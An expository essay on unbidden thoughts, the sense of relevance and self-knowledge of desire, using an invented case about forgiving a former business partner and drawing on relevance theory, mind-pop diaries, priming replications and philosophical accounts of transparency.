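# Unbidden thoughts, the sense of relevance, and motives that seem foreign

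## An unbidden thought and four questions about it

An unbidden thought is one that comes to mind without the person trying to call it up. Many are trivial, like a tune or a stray name. Some have practical consequences, as when it strikes a person that a certain concept matters to the question she is considering, or that she wants something she did not think she wanted. Philosophers of self-knowledge and agency have asked what a person can learn from such a thought, and experimental psychologists have tested how well people know where their thoughts and wishes come from.

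This report uses an invented example throughout. Mara and Tom once ran a business together, and Tom hid losses from her. He now proposes that they start again, and she is deciding whether to. As she thinks it over, the word "forgiveness" comes to mind, and a little later the thought that she wants to forgive him. This surprises her, because she thinks of herself as someone who does not forgive. She also remembers hearing a radio talk on forgiveness that morning.

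Mara could doubt several things here, and they are easy to run together:

1. Does the concept of forgiveness bear on what she is deciding?
2. What caused the thought that she wants to forgive Tom, and does it express a real desire?
3. If the desire is real, is it hers?
4. How much should it count in the decision?

The question about bearing concerns Tom, the losses and the proposed business. Mara feels that forgiveness matters to all this. We can call that feeling her sense of relevance, as distinct from whether forgiveness is in fact relevant. The question about causes concerns the thought's origin, meaning whatever made it arise, whether or not she knows what that was. Asking whether a desire is "hers" can sound odd, since nobody else has it, but people do talk this way about some of their motives, meaning states that incline them to act. For example, a smoker trying to quit may describe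 his craving as something that happens to him. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a person's own.

With small changes to the story, forgiveness could be relevant to Mara's decision without her having any desire to forgive Tom, or the reverse. Suppose Tom deceived her deliberately and has since admitted it, and the two of them would share an office. Whether Mara can stop holding the losses against him then matters to how the partnership would go. But the thought that she wants to forgive him might still be a phrase left over from the radio, with no inclination behind it. Or suppose she has wanted for years to be done with her anger, but all she has left to settle this week is whether the town can support another bakery. If the figures show that it can't, whoever her partner is, then forgiveness has no bearing on her decision, even though her desire to forgive Tom is real.

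The question about causes also has two parts that can have different answers. One is what brought the thought to mind, and the other is where any desire behind it came from. The talk may have prompted the word, since recent exposure to a concept can do that, even if the desire is ten years old. A thought with no such trigger could still be an idle daydream.

Now suppose Mara grew up in a house where refusing to make peace meant days of silence. She feels the old pull towards Tom strongly enough that she has caught herself drafting a friendly message, and she regards it much as the smoker regards his craving. The desire is real, but there is at least a case for saying that it is not hers. It may still deserve some weight, because if she is going to feel it in every negotiation with Tom, she would do well to have a lawyer fix the terms. Suppose instead that she wants to forgive him, is glad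 that she wants to, and then learns that he is hiding losses from his current partner. This desire is fully her own, but it should count for very little when she decides whether to sign.

The question of whether the desire is hers arises only if there is a desire. Apart from that, answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others.

### What Mara can find out by looking inward

Her natural first step is to consult her own mind. Philosophers call this introspection, a way of learning about one's own mental states that nobody else can use to learn about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions that few philosophers of mind would drop. The process must aim at judgments about the mind rather than the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on there now or was a moment ago.

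Mara can introspect that the word came to her, and that some warmth or dread came with it, but not that she will still feel kindly towards Tom after a year of shared accounts. The prevailing view among philosophers of mind is that she cannot directly introspect her own character either, and many of them hold that some desires are unconscious and cannot be introspected. So when she thinks "I am someone who does not forgive", she is not reporting something she has just found by introspection.

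Philosophers also disagree about whether introspection has to detect a state that existed beforehand. Suppose Mara asks herself whether she wants to forgive Tom and, in the course of answering, comes to want it. Her "yes" is then true, but she can't infer from it whether the original thought expressed a desire when it arrived.

The appeal to introspection rests on the idea of privileged access, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the idea that a person is better placed than anyone else to know her own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two claims within it: that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure, and that a person has a method for getting it which works only in her own case. Most philosophers accept both in some form, but few if any think this knowledge is completely secure. In the entry's example,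 Kate believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. She is mistaken about her own attitude, and she has also failed to notice that she trusts her mother.

A defender of stronger claims can reply that Kate relied on somebody else's word and did not introspect. Descartes thought that a person could avoid error about her sensations and emotions if she took care to judge only what her inner awareness contained, though he called this a very difficult rule to keep. By that standard, "the word 'forgiveness' just came to me" is fairly safe. "I want to forgive Tom" claims much more, because a desire is partly a disposition to act and feel in certain ways, and a single moment's awareness does not obviously show such dispositions.

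People's access to the causes of their thoughts looks weaker still. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, recounts a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people typically cannot observe the processes that produce their judgments and actions, and put together a plausible explanation afterwards. If that is right, Mara's sister, who knows about the radio talk and remembers how Mara spoke of Tom last month, may be as well placed as Mara to say why the word came up, though far worse placed to say that it came up at all. Sackur adds that people can report some simpler processes, such as where their attention went during a visual search, but leaves open whether this ability is continuous with knowing one's traits and dispositions. Being able to report such processes is therefore weak evidence that Mara knows whether she is a forgiving person.

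Mara's belief that she is unforgiving is part of her self-concept, her picture of what she is like, what she values and what she wants. *Me, Myself and My Insula* lists traits, beliefs, values, roles, social status, physical characteristics, goals and self-esteem as parts of the self-concept, and notes that most cognitive scientists think it depends heavily on memory of one's own life. It can also shift with what a person happens to remember. *Autobiographical memory retrieval in the context of self-schema updating* describes an experiment in which participants recalled episodes that either fitted a given trait or went against it. When the memories were about themselves, fitting episodes raised their ratings of themselves on the trait and contrary ones lowered them. A change in ratings is far from a change in character, but the result suggests that Mara's picture of herself might soften if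 she happened to think of the brother she made up with. Her surprise at the new thought shows that it does not fit that picture, but it does not show which of the two is wrong.

### What forgiveness is

Whether the concept bears on her decision depends partly on what forgiving Tom would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes the ordinary case as a relation between a victim, a wrongdoer and a particular wrong. On a standard view, the victim forgives by giving up her resentment towards the wrongdoer while still judging that he did wrong and had no good excuse. Resentment here means moral anger towards someone who showed her too little goodwill. Philosophers disagree about whether it includes a wish to hit back. Warmke (2015) notes that some describe it as a vindictive passion and others as a kind of moral protest.

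Stricter versions of this view hold that losing the anger is not enough for forgiveness. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, argues that the forgiver must hold on to three judgments: that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is someone from whom one can expect better, and that the victim has a claim not to suffer such treatment. Mara could easily give up one of these by telling herself that everybody fudges the books, that this is just how Tom is, or that with her own record she is in no position to complain. Her anger might well fade, but on Hieronymi's account she would not have forgiven him. She also would not have forgiven him if she took a pill that removed her resentment, because forgiving involves some change in how she sees the matter, which the pill would not bring about.

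Other philosophers find this too strict. Luke Russell sees nothing incoherent in a forgiveness pill, and critics point out that therapists often advise people to forgive for the sake of their own happiness. If all Mara wants in her second thought is to stop feeling angry, then on the strict view her desire is real but she has misnamed it.

Several other ways of getting past a wrong resemble forgiving. Mara would excuse Tom if she concluded that the deceit was not his fault, perhaps because someone coerced him or because he did not know about the losses and could not be expected to. Most philosophers think that this would leave nothing to forgive. A legal pardon cancels punishment, and only someone who holds the right office can grant one. If a court had fined Tom, an official could lift the fine without asking Mara. Forgetting removes the grievance by removing the memory, whereas Mara must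 still remember what Tom did when she forgives him. Reconciling means restoring the relationship, which she could do out of fear or financial need while still resenting him. Most philosophers hold that she could also forgive him and refuse ever to work with him again.

### When the concept applies

For forgiveness to be possible at all, on the usual view, three things must hold, and philosophers argue over the details of each.

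- *There is a wrong.* Many philosophers say that nobody can forgive an innocent person, so if Tom hid nothing, Mara could not forgive him even if she sincerely believed he had. Others think that she could, though it would be inappropriate. There is a further dispute about whether people can forgive character traits, or disappointments that involved no moral failing.
- *Someone is responsible for it.* If Tom was under heavy pressure, Mara might partly excuse him and partly forgive him. A few philosophers deny that excusing and forgiving exclude each other even in full. Sceptics about moral responsibility draw a more drastic conclusion: if nobody is ever to blame, every act of forgiveness includes a mistaken judgment.
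- *The person forgiving has standing to do so.* In this debate standing usually means being in a position to forgive at all, rightly or wrongly. Many restrict it to the victim. Some extend it to people whom the wrong harmed indirectly, such as a husband whose savings went into the firm, and some to others with a close tie to the victim or the wrongdoer. Whether family members can forgive on behalf of someone who has died is also in dispute.

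Mara meets all three as the story stands. Tom deceived her, he knew what he was doing, and she was his partner.

Two further conditions are more contentious. One is that Mara must have resented Tom before forgiving him, but some philosophers point to parents who seem to forgive a child without getting angry first. The other is that Tom must have apologised. Some hold that forgiveness requires repentance, while others think an apology is one of several good reasons to forgive, and that a victim may forgive without it as an act of generosity. Tom's apology would matter to Mara on either view, if only because it is some evidence that he will not do it again.

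The concept of forgiveness applies to Tom, but its relevance to the partnership depends heavily on the theory of forgiveness. A minority of philosophers hold that forgiveness includes reconciliation. If they are right, forgiving Tom would take Mara some way towards accepting his offer. On the more common view, she can forgive him and still turn him down, and forgiveness mainly affects what it would be like to work with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some disagreements over whether to forgive are about what the word means. One friend might urge Mara to forgive Tom and another urge her not to, even though both think she should let go of her anger and stay out of business with him.

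## Whether the feeling that a concept is relevant can be trusted

When the word "forgiveness" strikes Mara as important, her only evidence is the feeling that it is relevant. She has not compared theories of forgiveness or asked what each would imply about Tom's offer. The feeling could still be good evidence. People often recognise a face before they can say what is familiar about it, and they are usually right. To find out whether Mara's feeling is reliable, we need a standard of relevance that does not depend on the feeling, and some idea of what produces it.

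### What makes a thought relevant

Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber developed a standard of relevance to explain how listeners grasp what speakers mean. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) applies it to thoughts and memories as well as remarks. They define an input to someone's thinking as relevant to her when processing it, together with what she already assumes, makes a worthwhile difference to her picture of the world. They call such a difference a positive cognitive effect.

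The most important kind is a conclusion that follows from the new input and the existing assumptions together, but from neither alone. In their example, someone sees his train arriving, looks at his watch, recalls the timetable and concludes that the train is late. An input can also lead him to revise or give up an assumption, or it can strengthen one, as when another late train confirms his impression that the service is getting worse.

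Other things being equal, a thought is more relevant the greater its positive effects and the less effort it takes to process. If a guest who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken asks her host what is for dinner, the answer "chicken" is more relevant to her than "meat", because it implies everything "meat" does and more. It is also more relevant than a sentence that means the same but requires arithmetic to understand. Wilson and Sperber offer no unit of relevance, and they accept that some pairs of inputs cannot be ranked.

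False conclusions do not count as positive effects. Suppose Mara goes from "I could forgive Tom" to "then he will be honest with me this time". That would feel like a big step forward, but it has no value if he is not going to be honest, and she cannot find out whether he is by looking inward. The definition also concerns relevance to a person, which is broader than relevance to a question. The word "forgiveness" might remind Mara to ring her brother, and she may be glad it did, but it bears on the partnership only if it affects her view of the partnership.

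Wilson and Sperber also claim that human cognition tends to maximise relevance. Evolution has favoured efficient minds, they say, so memory tends automatically to bring up assumptions that may be relevant. If they are right, there is some reason to think that a thought that comes unbidden during a deliberation is relevant. But a general tendency still allows many irrelevant thoughts. It also allows a particular kind of error, because relevance is defined by effort as well as effects. The radio talk has made "forgiveness" an easier concept for Mara to recall and use. Lower effort makes a thought more relevant if it has some positive effects, but it gives her no reason to believe that the thought has any.

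A speaker who wants to be understood will try to make his meaning easy to find, so if a listener finds one interpretation of a remark much easier to reach than the others, she has some reason to think he meant it. Wilson and Sperber note that this advantage is specific to overt communication. Nobody chose the word "forgiveness" to help Mara decide about Tom, and the broadcaster had never heard of him. If the word seems apt to her mainly because it came easily, she is treating it as though someone had chosen it to tell her something.

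### Why no reasoner can check every concept

Mara does not have time to consider every concept on its merits instead of relying on the feeling. If she had 20,000 concepts and spent five seconds on each, she would need nearly 28 hours. Because a concept often matters only in combination with something else, she would also have to consider them in pairs, which would take about 32 years at the same rate.

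Researchers in artificial intelligence faced a related difficulty, which they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) explains that they wanted to represent the effects of an action in logic without listing the very large number of things the action leaves unchanged. When a robot moves a cup, for example, the cup keeps its colour and the door stays shut. This is too obvious for people to mention, but a program that reasons by logic alone cannot conclude it unless its designers provide for it. Researchers now have workable ways of doing so, and the entry describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

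Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one. It is hard to say how people seem able to decide on the basis of what is relevant without explicitly considering everything that is not. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could update them when it acts so that they stay roughly true. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs the robot should re-evaluate. Going through the beliefs one by one to set aside the irrelevant ones would not solve the problem, because it means considering each of them. A fixed list of topics to skip would be little better, because what matters depends on one's other beliefs. For example, the price of flour has no obvious connection with Tom's honesty, but it becomes relevant if flour has become cheaper while his reported costs have gone up. One response is that people do not solve the problem, but get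 by with rough procedures that usually bring up enough of what matters.

Mara's sense of relevance could be one of those procedures. She has to rely on it, or on something like it, to decide which concepts to look at, but that doesn't mean she must keep relying on it afterward. Once "forgiveness" has come up, she has only one concept to check, which might take ten minutes.

The procedure can also miss relevant concepts. Limited liability could protect Mara's savings if Tom hid losses again, but it may never occur to her. A concept she never thinks of cannot feel relevant to her, so she should also look for gaps in another way, such as by asking an accountant.

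### Words that come from nowhere

Psychologists use the term mind-pop for a word, image or tune that comes to mind without an attempt to recall it. Kvavilashvili and Mandler, in *Out of one's mind* (2004), distinguish mind-pops from involuntary memories of episodes in one's own life, which include a time and place. Kvavilashvili kept a diary of her own mind-pops for 19 weeks and, two years later, for another 18. She wrote down each one as soon as she could, along with what she had been doing and thinking. Then she looked for a trigger in her surroundings or thoughts, and for an earlier encounter with the same word or something related to it.

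She recorded 428 mind-pops. She found a possible trigger for 20% of them and an earlier encounter, from a few seconds to two months before, for 49%. Fifty psychology students then each kept a similar diary for a week and recorded a total of 74 mind-pops. They found a trigger for 37% and an earlier encounter for 42%. When the same students recorded memories of episodes from their own lives, they could name a trigger for 80%.

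Some of the searches for triggers took work. The word "Pickering" meant nothing to Kvavilashvili until she went back to a list of 86 surnames she had read for work the evening before and found it there. "Acapulco" also puzzled her until a relative pointed out that the television news had mentioned it 45 minutes earlier. "Millennium Dome" came to her just after she glanced towards a packet of wafers. When she turned the packet round, she found the words "Miller's Damsel" on it. She was also willing to count a thought about salting water as a trigger for the surname "Pinker", since it might have led there through the phrase "a pinch of salt".

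Because that standard is so loose, the 20% is probably too high. The 49% is harder to judge without knowing how often the same search would turn up a recent encounter with a word picked at random. Kvavilashvili was also the person testing the idea that earlier encounters cause mind-pops, so she had reason to look hard for them. Still, in 72% of the cases where she found an earlier encounter, it was with the very same item, which would be quite a coincidence for a word like "Acapulco".

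Kvavilashvili has explained the idea to Scientific American with the example of walking past a fish-and-chip shop. The sight activates the concept of fish and many related ones, some of which may stay active for hours or even days. Something else in the surroundings can then bring one of them to mind, and it seems to have come out of nowhere. If so, the arrival of Mara's word isn't mysterious. Unlike Kvavilashvili, who often couldn't recall a source, Mara remembers the radio talk. If she had forgotten it, the word might well have impressed her more.

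But most of Kvavilashvili's mind-pops did not feel relevant. She was usually surprised by how little they had to do with what she was doing or thinking. Exposure can evidently bring a word to mind without making it feel relevant, so Mara's feeling needs a further explanation. The obvious candidate is that she was thinking about a man who wronged her. Kvavilashvili had 82% of her mind-pops during routine actions such as brushing her teeth or ironing, so the diaries may be a poor guide to what happens when a fitting word comes to mind during a hard decision.

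The feeling of irrelevance was not very reliable either. In 72 cases the mind-pop was a word whose meaning Kvavilashvili believed she did not know. She eventually found 20 triggers related to such words by meaning or association, and in 19 of those cases she saw the connection only after looking the word up in a dictionary. She had apparently known more about these words than she realised. This is some reason not to dismiss a thought merely because it seems irrelevant, but not a strong one, because a word can be connected with what someone is thinking about and still be of no use to her. For example, "Jingle Bell" came to Kvavilashvili half an hour after she received a leaflet offering a Christmas catalogue, but it would not have helped her choose anything from the catalogue.

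### What recent exposure does to a judgment

If exposure can bring a word to mind, it might also affect people's later judgments. Psychologists call this priming. Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, tested it by giving 60 Princeton students two studies that seemed unrelated. In the first, the students named the background colours of slides while holding words in memory, and four of the ten words described personality traits. In the second, they read about a man called Donald, who seeks out dangerous sports, knows that he is good at things, relies on nobody and rarely changes his mind. Earlier readers had split about evenly over whether to call this sort of behaviour adventurous or reckless, persistent or stubborn.

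Of ten students who had been holding in mind flattering words that fitted Donald, such as "adventurous", seven later described him mostly favourably in their own words and one mostly unfavourably. Of ten who had been holding in mind unflattering words that fitted him, such as "reckless", one described him mostly favourably and seven mostly unfavourably. Words that did not fit Donald, such as "neat" or "clumsy", had no such effect. Of the trait words the students chose, 55% were synonyms that had not appeared in the first task, so the students were not just repeating what they had seen.

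If this result holds more generally, exposure influences which concept we choose among those that fit about equally well, but it does not make an unsuitable concept seem suitable. This is only partly reassuring for Mara. Forgiveness fits what happened between her and Tom, but so do prudence, loyalty and pride. If the talk had been about prudence, she might now feel that prudence is what matters.

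Chris Loersch and Keith Payne proposed the situated inference model to explain how such an effect could come about. On this account, exposure often changes only how easily related content comes to mind. The content affects a judgment when the person mistakes it for her own response to whatever she is attending to. The effect depends on the question she is considering. If she is judging someone, she takes the content as her impression of him, and if she is deciding what to do, she may take it as an inclination. Mara is asking herself what matters about Tom's offer, so she takes a word still in her mind from the radio as her answer.

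According to the model, the mistake should be less likely once she has traced the word to the radio. Higgins and his co-authors found a result that may support this, although they had not predicted it. When the students rated how desirable a person Donald was, on a scale from −5 to +5, the flattering and unflattering words made little difference straight after the reading (0.8 against 0.3). Ten to fourteen days later the gap was much larger (1.0 against −0.8). The researchers suggest that the students at first noticed their descriptions were slanted and allowed for it, but later no longer did.

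All of this deserves much less confidence in light of what has happened since. By the time *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology* (Molden, 2014) introduced a special issue of a journal on the subject, priming was openly disputed. The best-known test concerns an experiment that Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer published in 1979. Their participants unscrambled short sentences, many of them hostile, such as "break his nose", and then read about another Donald, whose behaviour could pass for hostile or not. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about three points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. The 96 participants were divided among so many conditions that each condition had only four people.

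McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the main comparison with 5,610 participants in 22 laboratories. The difference was 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. When participants rated a list of ambiguous acts, the difference was the same size but in the opposite direction. The original paper may contain a statistical error, which would account for some of the gap between its result and the replication's. An earlier meta-analysis found that priming changed judgments of other people by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, though selective publication may well have inflated this figure.

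Defenders of the original finding could object that the replication took place in lecture halls, in groups of at least 50, whereas Srull and Wyer had worked with groups of four to eight. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore moved the experiment into laboratories at 29 sites in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). They asked participants whether the sentences had influenced them, and had each site run a second version with its own sentences and stories. The effects were 0.09 standard deviations with the common materials and 0.05 with the local ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The researchers advise others not to spend more money looking for the effect this way.

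These are strong results about a fairly narrow claim, that unscrambling hostile sentences changes how hostile a stranger seems. They don't undermine the much better established finding that recent exposure to a word makes it easier to recognise or produce. Neither project repeated the procedure that Higgins and his colleagues used, in which people chose their own words for Donald. But that study had only ten people in each condition and comes from the same line of research, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it. The same caution applies to the situated inference model, which was developed partly to organise findings of this kind.

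The radio talk therefore explains why the word came to Mara, but it doesn't explain well any softening in her opinion of Tom. Her sister would be claiming more than the evidence supports if she told her, "You only think better of him because of that programme."

### Insight and the feeling of being right

None of these experiments measured how often a thought that feels right is right, but research on insight comes closer. In *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often than Analytic Solutions*, Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people four kinds of puzzle and asked after each answer whether it had come suddenly or step by step. In one kind, the solver sees three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them (here, "apple"). Sudden answers to these word puzzles were correct 94% of the time, compared with 78% for answers reached step by step.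 In a visual puzzle, the figures were 78% and 63%.

The researchers think that a sudden answer appears only once some unconscious process has finished, whereas people who work step by step can guess when time is running out. The errors fit this explanation, since the step-by-step solvers tended to give wrong answers where they could have given none. Some of the advantage of insight may therefore come from the step-by-step solvers' guesses. Each puzzle also has a single correct answer, which the solver can confirm at a glance because she knows that "pineapple" is a word. An "aha" should be fairly reliable under those conditions, but Mara has no comparable way to check her word.

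In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether an "aha" feeling from solving an anagram could make a claim seem truer. They asked 300 people to rate the truth of various claims, some of which contained a scrambled word that participants had to unscramble first. Solving an anagram is no evidence for a claim, but participants gave higher ratings to claims whose anagram they had solved, including false ones. The effect was largest, at about 0.6 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" as they solved it. Two years later the group reported a replication with 3,000 participants, which also found the effect for broad claims about life, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. In a further experiment with about 1,500 people, the effect appeared only when the "aha" and the claim came at the same moment.

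Given that limit on timing, the emotion Mara felt during the radio talk in the morning, however strong, is unlikely to have made a thought in the evening seem truer, at least in this way. She has more reason to be careful if she was finishing a crossword while she thought about Tom.

The two findings are compatible. In the puzzle experiments the "aha" came from the answer itself, and in the anagram experiments it came from something else happening at the time. A person who has the feeling may be unable to tell which caused it.

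In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) studied how people respond to this sort of feeling. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind to a reasoning problem and rated how right it felt, which the researchers call the feeling of rightness. They could then take as long as they liked over a final answer. When the first answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right. If the talk made "forgiveness" come to Mara's mind quickly, it may feel right for that reason, and so she may not stop to check it.

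Later work with the two-answer procedure suggests the feeling is more trustworthy. In *Fast Logic?*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) made people give their first answer under heavy time pressure, and found that those who ended up with the correct answer had often given it at once. People who fell for a tempting wrong answer were on average less confident than they were on similar problems without a trap. So a faint doubt can indicate a mistake even when the person cannot say what is wrong. But these problems, too, had known solutions, and the experimenters had designed the traps.

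### What the feeling is worth

Nobody has measured how often a sense of relevance is correct in decisions like Mara's, but we can work out how much it should influence her under different assumptions. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that before she has any feeling about it, Mara gives a probability of 0.2 that forgiveness bears on her question. Suppose also that when a concept is relevant to a question of hers, she gets the feeling 60% of the time, and that when it is irrelevant she gets it 10% of the time. Now imagine 100 cases like this one. In 20 of them the concept is relevant, and she has the feeling in 12 of those. In the other 80 it is irrelevant, and she has the feeling in 8. So she has it 20 times in all, and it is correct in 12 of them. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

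(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

The feeling has greatly raised her probability that the concept is relevant, from 0.2 to 0.6. Now suppose she has recently heard the concept discussed, and this makes the feeling more common in both cases, at 70% when the concept is relevant and 40% when it is not.

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

| | Feeling occurs, concept relevant (of 20) | Feeling occurs, concept irrelevant (of 80) | Probability of relevance, given the feeling |
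|---|---|---|---|
| No recent exposure | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Recent exposure | 14 | 32 | about 0.30 |

After exposure, Mara is slightly more likely to notice a relevant concept, but the feeling is much weaker evidence of relevance. She is only 1.75 times as likely to have the feeling about a relevant concept as about an irrelevant one, compared with six times as likely without exposure. The feeling still raises the probability that the concept is relevant from 0.2 to 0.30. Remembering the radio talk is therefore a reason for her to trust the feeling less, but not to think that forgiveness is irrelevant.

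The result depends heavily on the 40%. The failed replications can't establish that figure, because they measured ratings of a stranger, not a sense of relevance, but they do count against assuming that a passing exposure has dramatic effects. If exposure raised the rate for irrelevant concepts only from 10% to 15%, and left the rate for relevant concepts at 60%, the answer would be 0.5, and Mara would have little reason to worry about the talk. If it brought both rates to 70%, the feeling would be no evidence of relevance, and the answer would return to 0.2.

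The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone whose offer came from an old friend who had never wronged her would start far below 0.2. Mara might reasonably start higher, given what Tom did. If she starts at 0.5, the feeling raises that to about 0.86 without recent exposure and to about 0.64 with it.

Mara should not count the same feeling twice. If "forgiveness" comes back to her five times during the afternoon, each time seeming important, the talk may have caused all five, in which case the later ones add little to the first. The opinion of someone who did not hear the talk is better evidence. Suppose her sister missed the programme and brings up forgiveness unprompted when Mara asks her what to consider about the offer. If the sister's sense of relevance has the rates of 60% and 10%, and is independent of Mara's, the probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.72. It is unlikely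 to be fully independent, since they grew up in the same house and may overlook the same things, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

On these assumptions, the absence of the feeling is weaker evidence. If Mara considers a concept she hasn't recently been exposed to and doesn't feel that it is relevant, the probability that it is relevant falls from 0.2 to 0.1. That is a reason to look at other things first, but if she dropped every such concept, she would be wrong one time in ten.

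### Checking the concept against the question

Whatever figures Mara chooses, checking directly whether forgiveness is relevant will usually help her more than refining her estimate of how far to trust her feeling that it is. To check, she has to ask what would follow about Tom's offer if forgiveness were relevant.

She has to make the question specific first, since almost any concept can seem relevant to "what should I do about Tom?" The decision about the partnership contains several smaller questions. Is there enough demand for what they would sell? Will Tom report the figures honestly? Could the two of them work in the same room? What would she lose if it failed?

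Then she can ask whether the answer to each of these smaller questions would be any different if she forgave him. This applies Wilson and Sperber's idea of a conclusion that follows from a thought and its context together. From "I have forgiven Tom" and "we would see each other every day" she can conclude that the days would probably be less tense, but she can't conclude anything about next year's sales by combining the same thought with last year's sales figures. If forgiving him wouldn't change the answer to a question, forgiveness is irrelevant to that question, however strongly she feels otherwise.

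Mara's case meets the usual conditions for forgiveness, but that only shows that she could forgive Tom. People can easily mistake a word that describes their situation for one that matters to their decision. "Reckless" and "adventurous" were both fair descriptions of Donald, but someone deciding whether to lend him money would need to know other things about him.

Sometimes the check fails for the word that came to mind but succeeds for a closely related one. Over a quarter of the earlier encounters that Kvavilashvili traced were with something related to the mind-pop rather than the same item. For example, an image of a zoo entrance came to her a few minutes after she had been thinking about a nearby television building. Mara's word may be similarly related to the idea she needs. Thinking about forgiveness doesn't help her judge whether Tom will report the figures honestly, but trust is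 an obvious thing to consider next. Trust is a separate question, because she might forgive him completely and still have good reason to expect him to hide a bad month. If her sense of relevance was a response to that risk, she had noticed something real but associated it with the wrong word.

To help check whether she is giving forgiveness special treatment, Mara could ask the same questions about prudence or loyalty. If prudence leads her to ask for monthly accounts and a limit on what she invests, while forgiveness leads only to a thought about the mood in the office, she has learned something about their relative importance that she could not have learned from how each felt.

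Mara's check shows that forgiveness is relevant to her relationship with Tom, and therefore to whether she could bear to work with him, but not to whether the business is sound. She will need to see the books to judge that.

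## How people find out what they want

Mara also had the thought that she wants to forgive Tom. She can't check that against the books, because it is a claim about her. Philosophers disagree about how people find out what they want. Some think Mara should consider what there is to be said for forgiving Tom. This is the transparency method, in which someone answers a question about her own state of mind by thinking about whatever that state is about. Krista Lawlor thinks people often instead notice the thoughts, feelings and images that come to them and infer what is causing them, which she calls causal self-interpretation.

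### Looking outward

The transparency method began as an account of belief. Gareth Evans, whom Lauren Ashwell quotes in *Knowing Our Desires*, pointed out in 1982 that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to think about the world rather than himself, and consider the same things he would to answer whether there will be one.

In *Knowing What I Want* (2011), Alex Byrne turns this into a rule, "if p, believe that you believe that p", where p stands for any claim. Although many things are true that a given person doesn't believe, following the rule leads to a true conclusion, because a person has to believe a premise in order to reason from it. If Mara reasons from "Tom hid the losses" to "I believe that Tom hid the losses", her conclusion is true even if Tom hid nothing. If she reasoned in the same way to "my sister believes that Tom hid the losses", she could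 easily be wrong. Byrne thinks this explains both why people's knowledge of their own beliefs is so secure and why the method works only in one's own case.

How people know what they want is harder to explain than how they know what they believe. Someone can answer "Do I believe it?" by asking "Is it true?", but Byrne quotes several philosophers who doubt that any question about the world can be used in the same way to answer "Do I want this?" In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran proposes the question of whether the thing is worth wanting. He holds that a rational person who wonders whether she wants something will ordinarily weigh the reasons for wanting it and make up her mind. As Lawlor explains in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), Moran claims that to know a desire in the ordinary first-person way, she has to see reasons for it when she says she has it, even if the desire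 did not begin in deliberation.

Moran himself asked what entitles anyone to proceed like this, since the reasons for expecting rain concern the weather and not the person who expects it. In a passage that *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes, he says that without some reply, a person has no right to answer a question about her belief by considering the weather. His own reply appeals to agency. Someone who deliberates about what to believe has to assume that the deliberation will settle what she does believe.

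That assumption is much less safe for desire. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, describes someone who decides that it would be good to cycle to work but still wants to drive, and someone who decides that speaking his mind to his boss would be a bad move but still wants to do it. Moran applies his account only to desires that depend on judgment, such as wanting to change jobs, and not to bodily appetites such as hunger. But the desire to tell off one's boss is hardly a bodily appetite. Moran later conceded that someone can be attracted to an activity precisely because it is disgusting, and may still acknowledge the desire as his own. Webber concludes that a person who wants to know whether she desires something must ask whether it attracts her, not whether it is good. To answer that by deliberating, she would already need to know some of her other desires.

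Suppose Mara weighs the reasons and decides that forgiving Tom would be good for her. Like the man who wants to drive, she might still not have the desire that fits her judgment. Even if her judgment did make her want to forgive him, the thought that surprised her might not have expressed a desire.

### A rule for desire

Byrne offers a rule that doesn't require people to make up their minds again. In his example, a companion asks whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, decides the Indian restaurant is the best option, and says he wants to go there. This suggests the rule "if doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it".

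Byrne finds two faults with this version. He might also want to go to the sushi bar, and know that he does, although it is only second best. And the best option may be something he doesn't want, such as dinner with a bore who will refuse to publish Byrne's poetry if he cancels. So he replaces "best" with "desirable", in the dictionary sense of having qualities that cause people to want a thing, such as being pleasant or excellent. This fixes both faults, because the sushi bar is desirable and the dinner is not.

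The rule would be useless if "desirable" here just meant "desired". Byrne argues that it doesn't, since people rarely treat their own desires as considerations for or against an option. Someone deciding whether to join a discussion wonders whether she will say something clever or embarrass herself, rather than whether she wants to join in.

Unlike the rule for belief, this one can lead to false conclusions. In Byrne's example, he is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne replies that people mostly want what they think desirable, so someone who follows the rule will mostly be right. He adds that other evidence can stop a person from applying it. On the sofa, he knows that he intends to stay there, and that staying is neither desirable nor better overall than cycling. If he wanted to go, he would presumably be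 getting on the bike.

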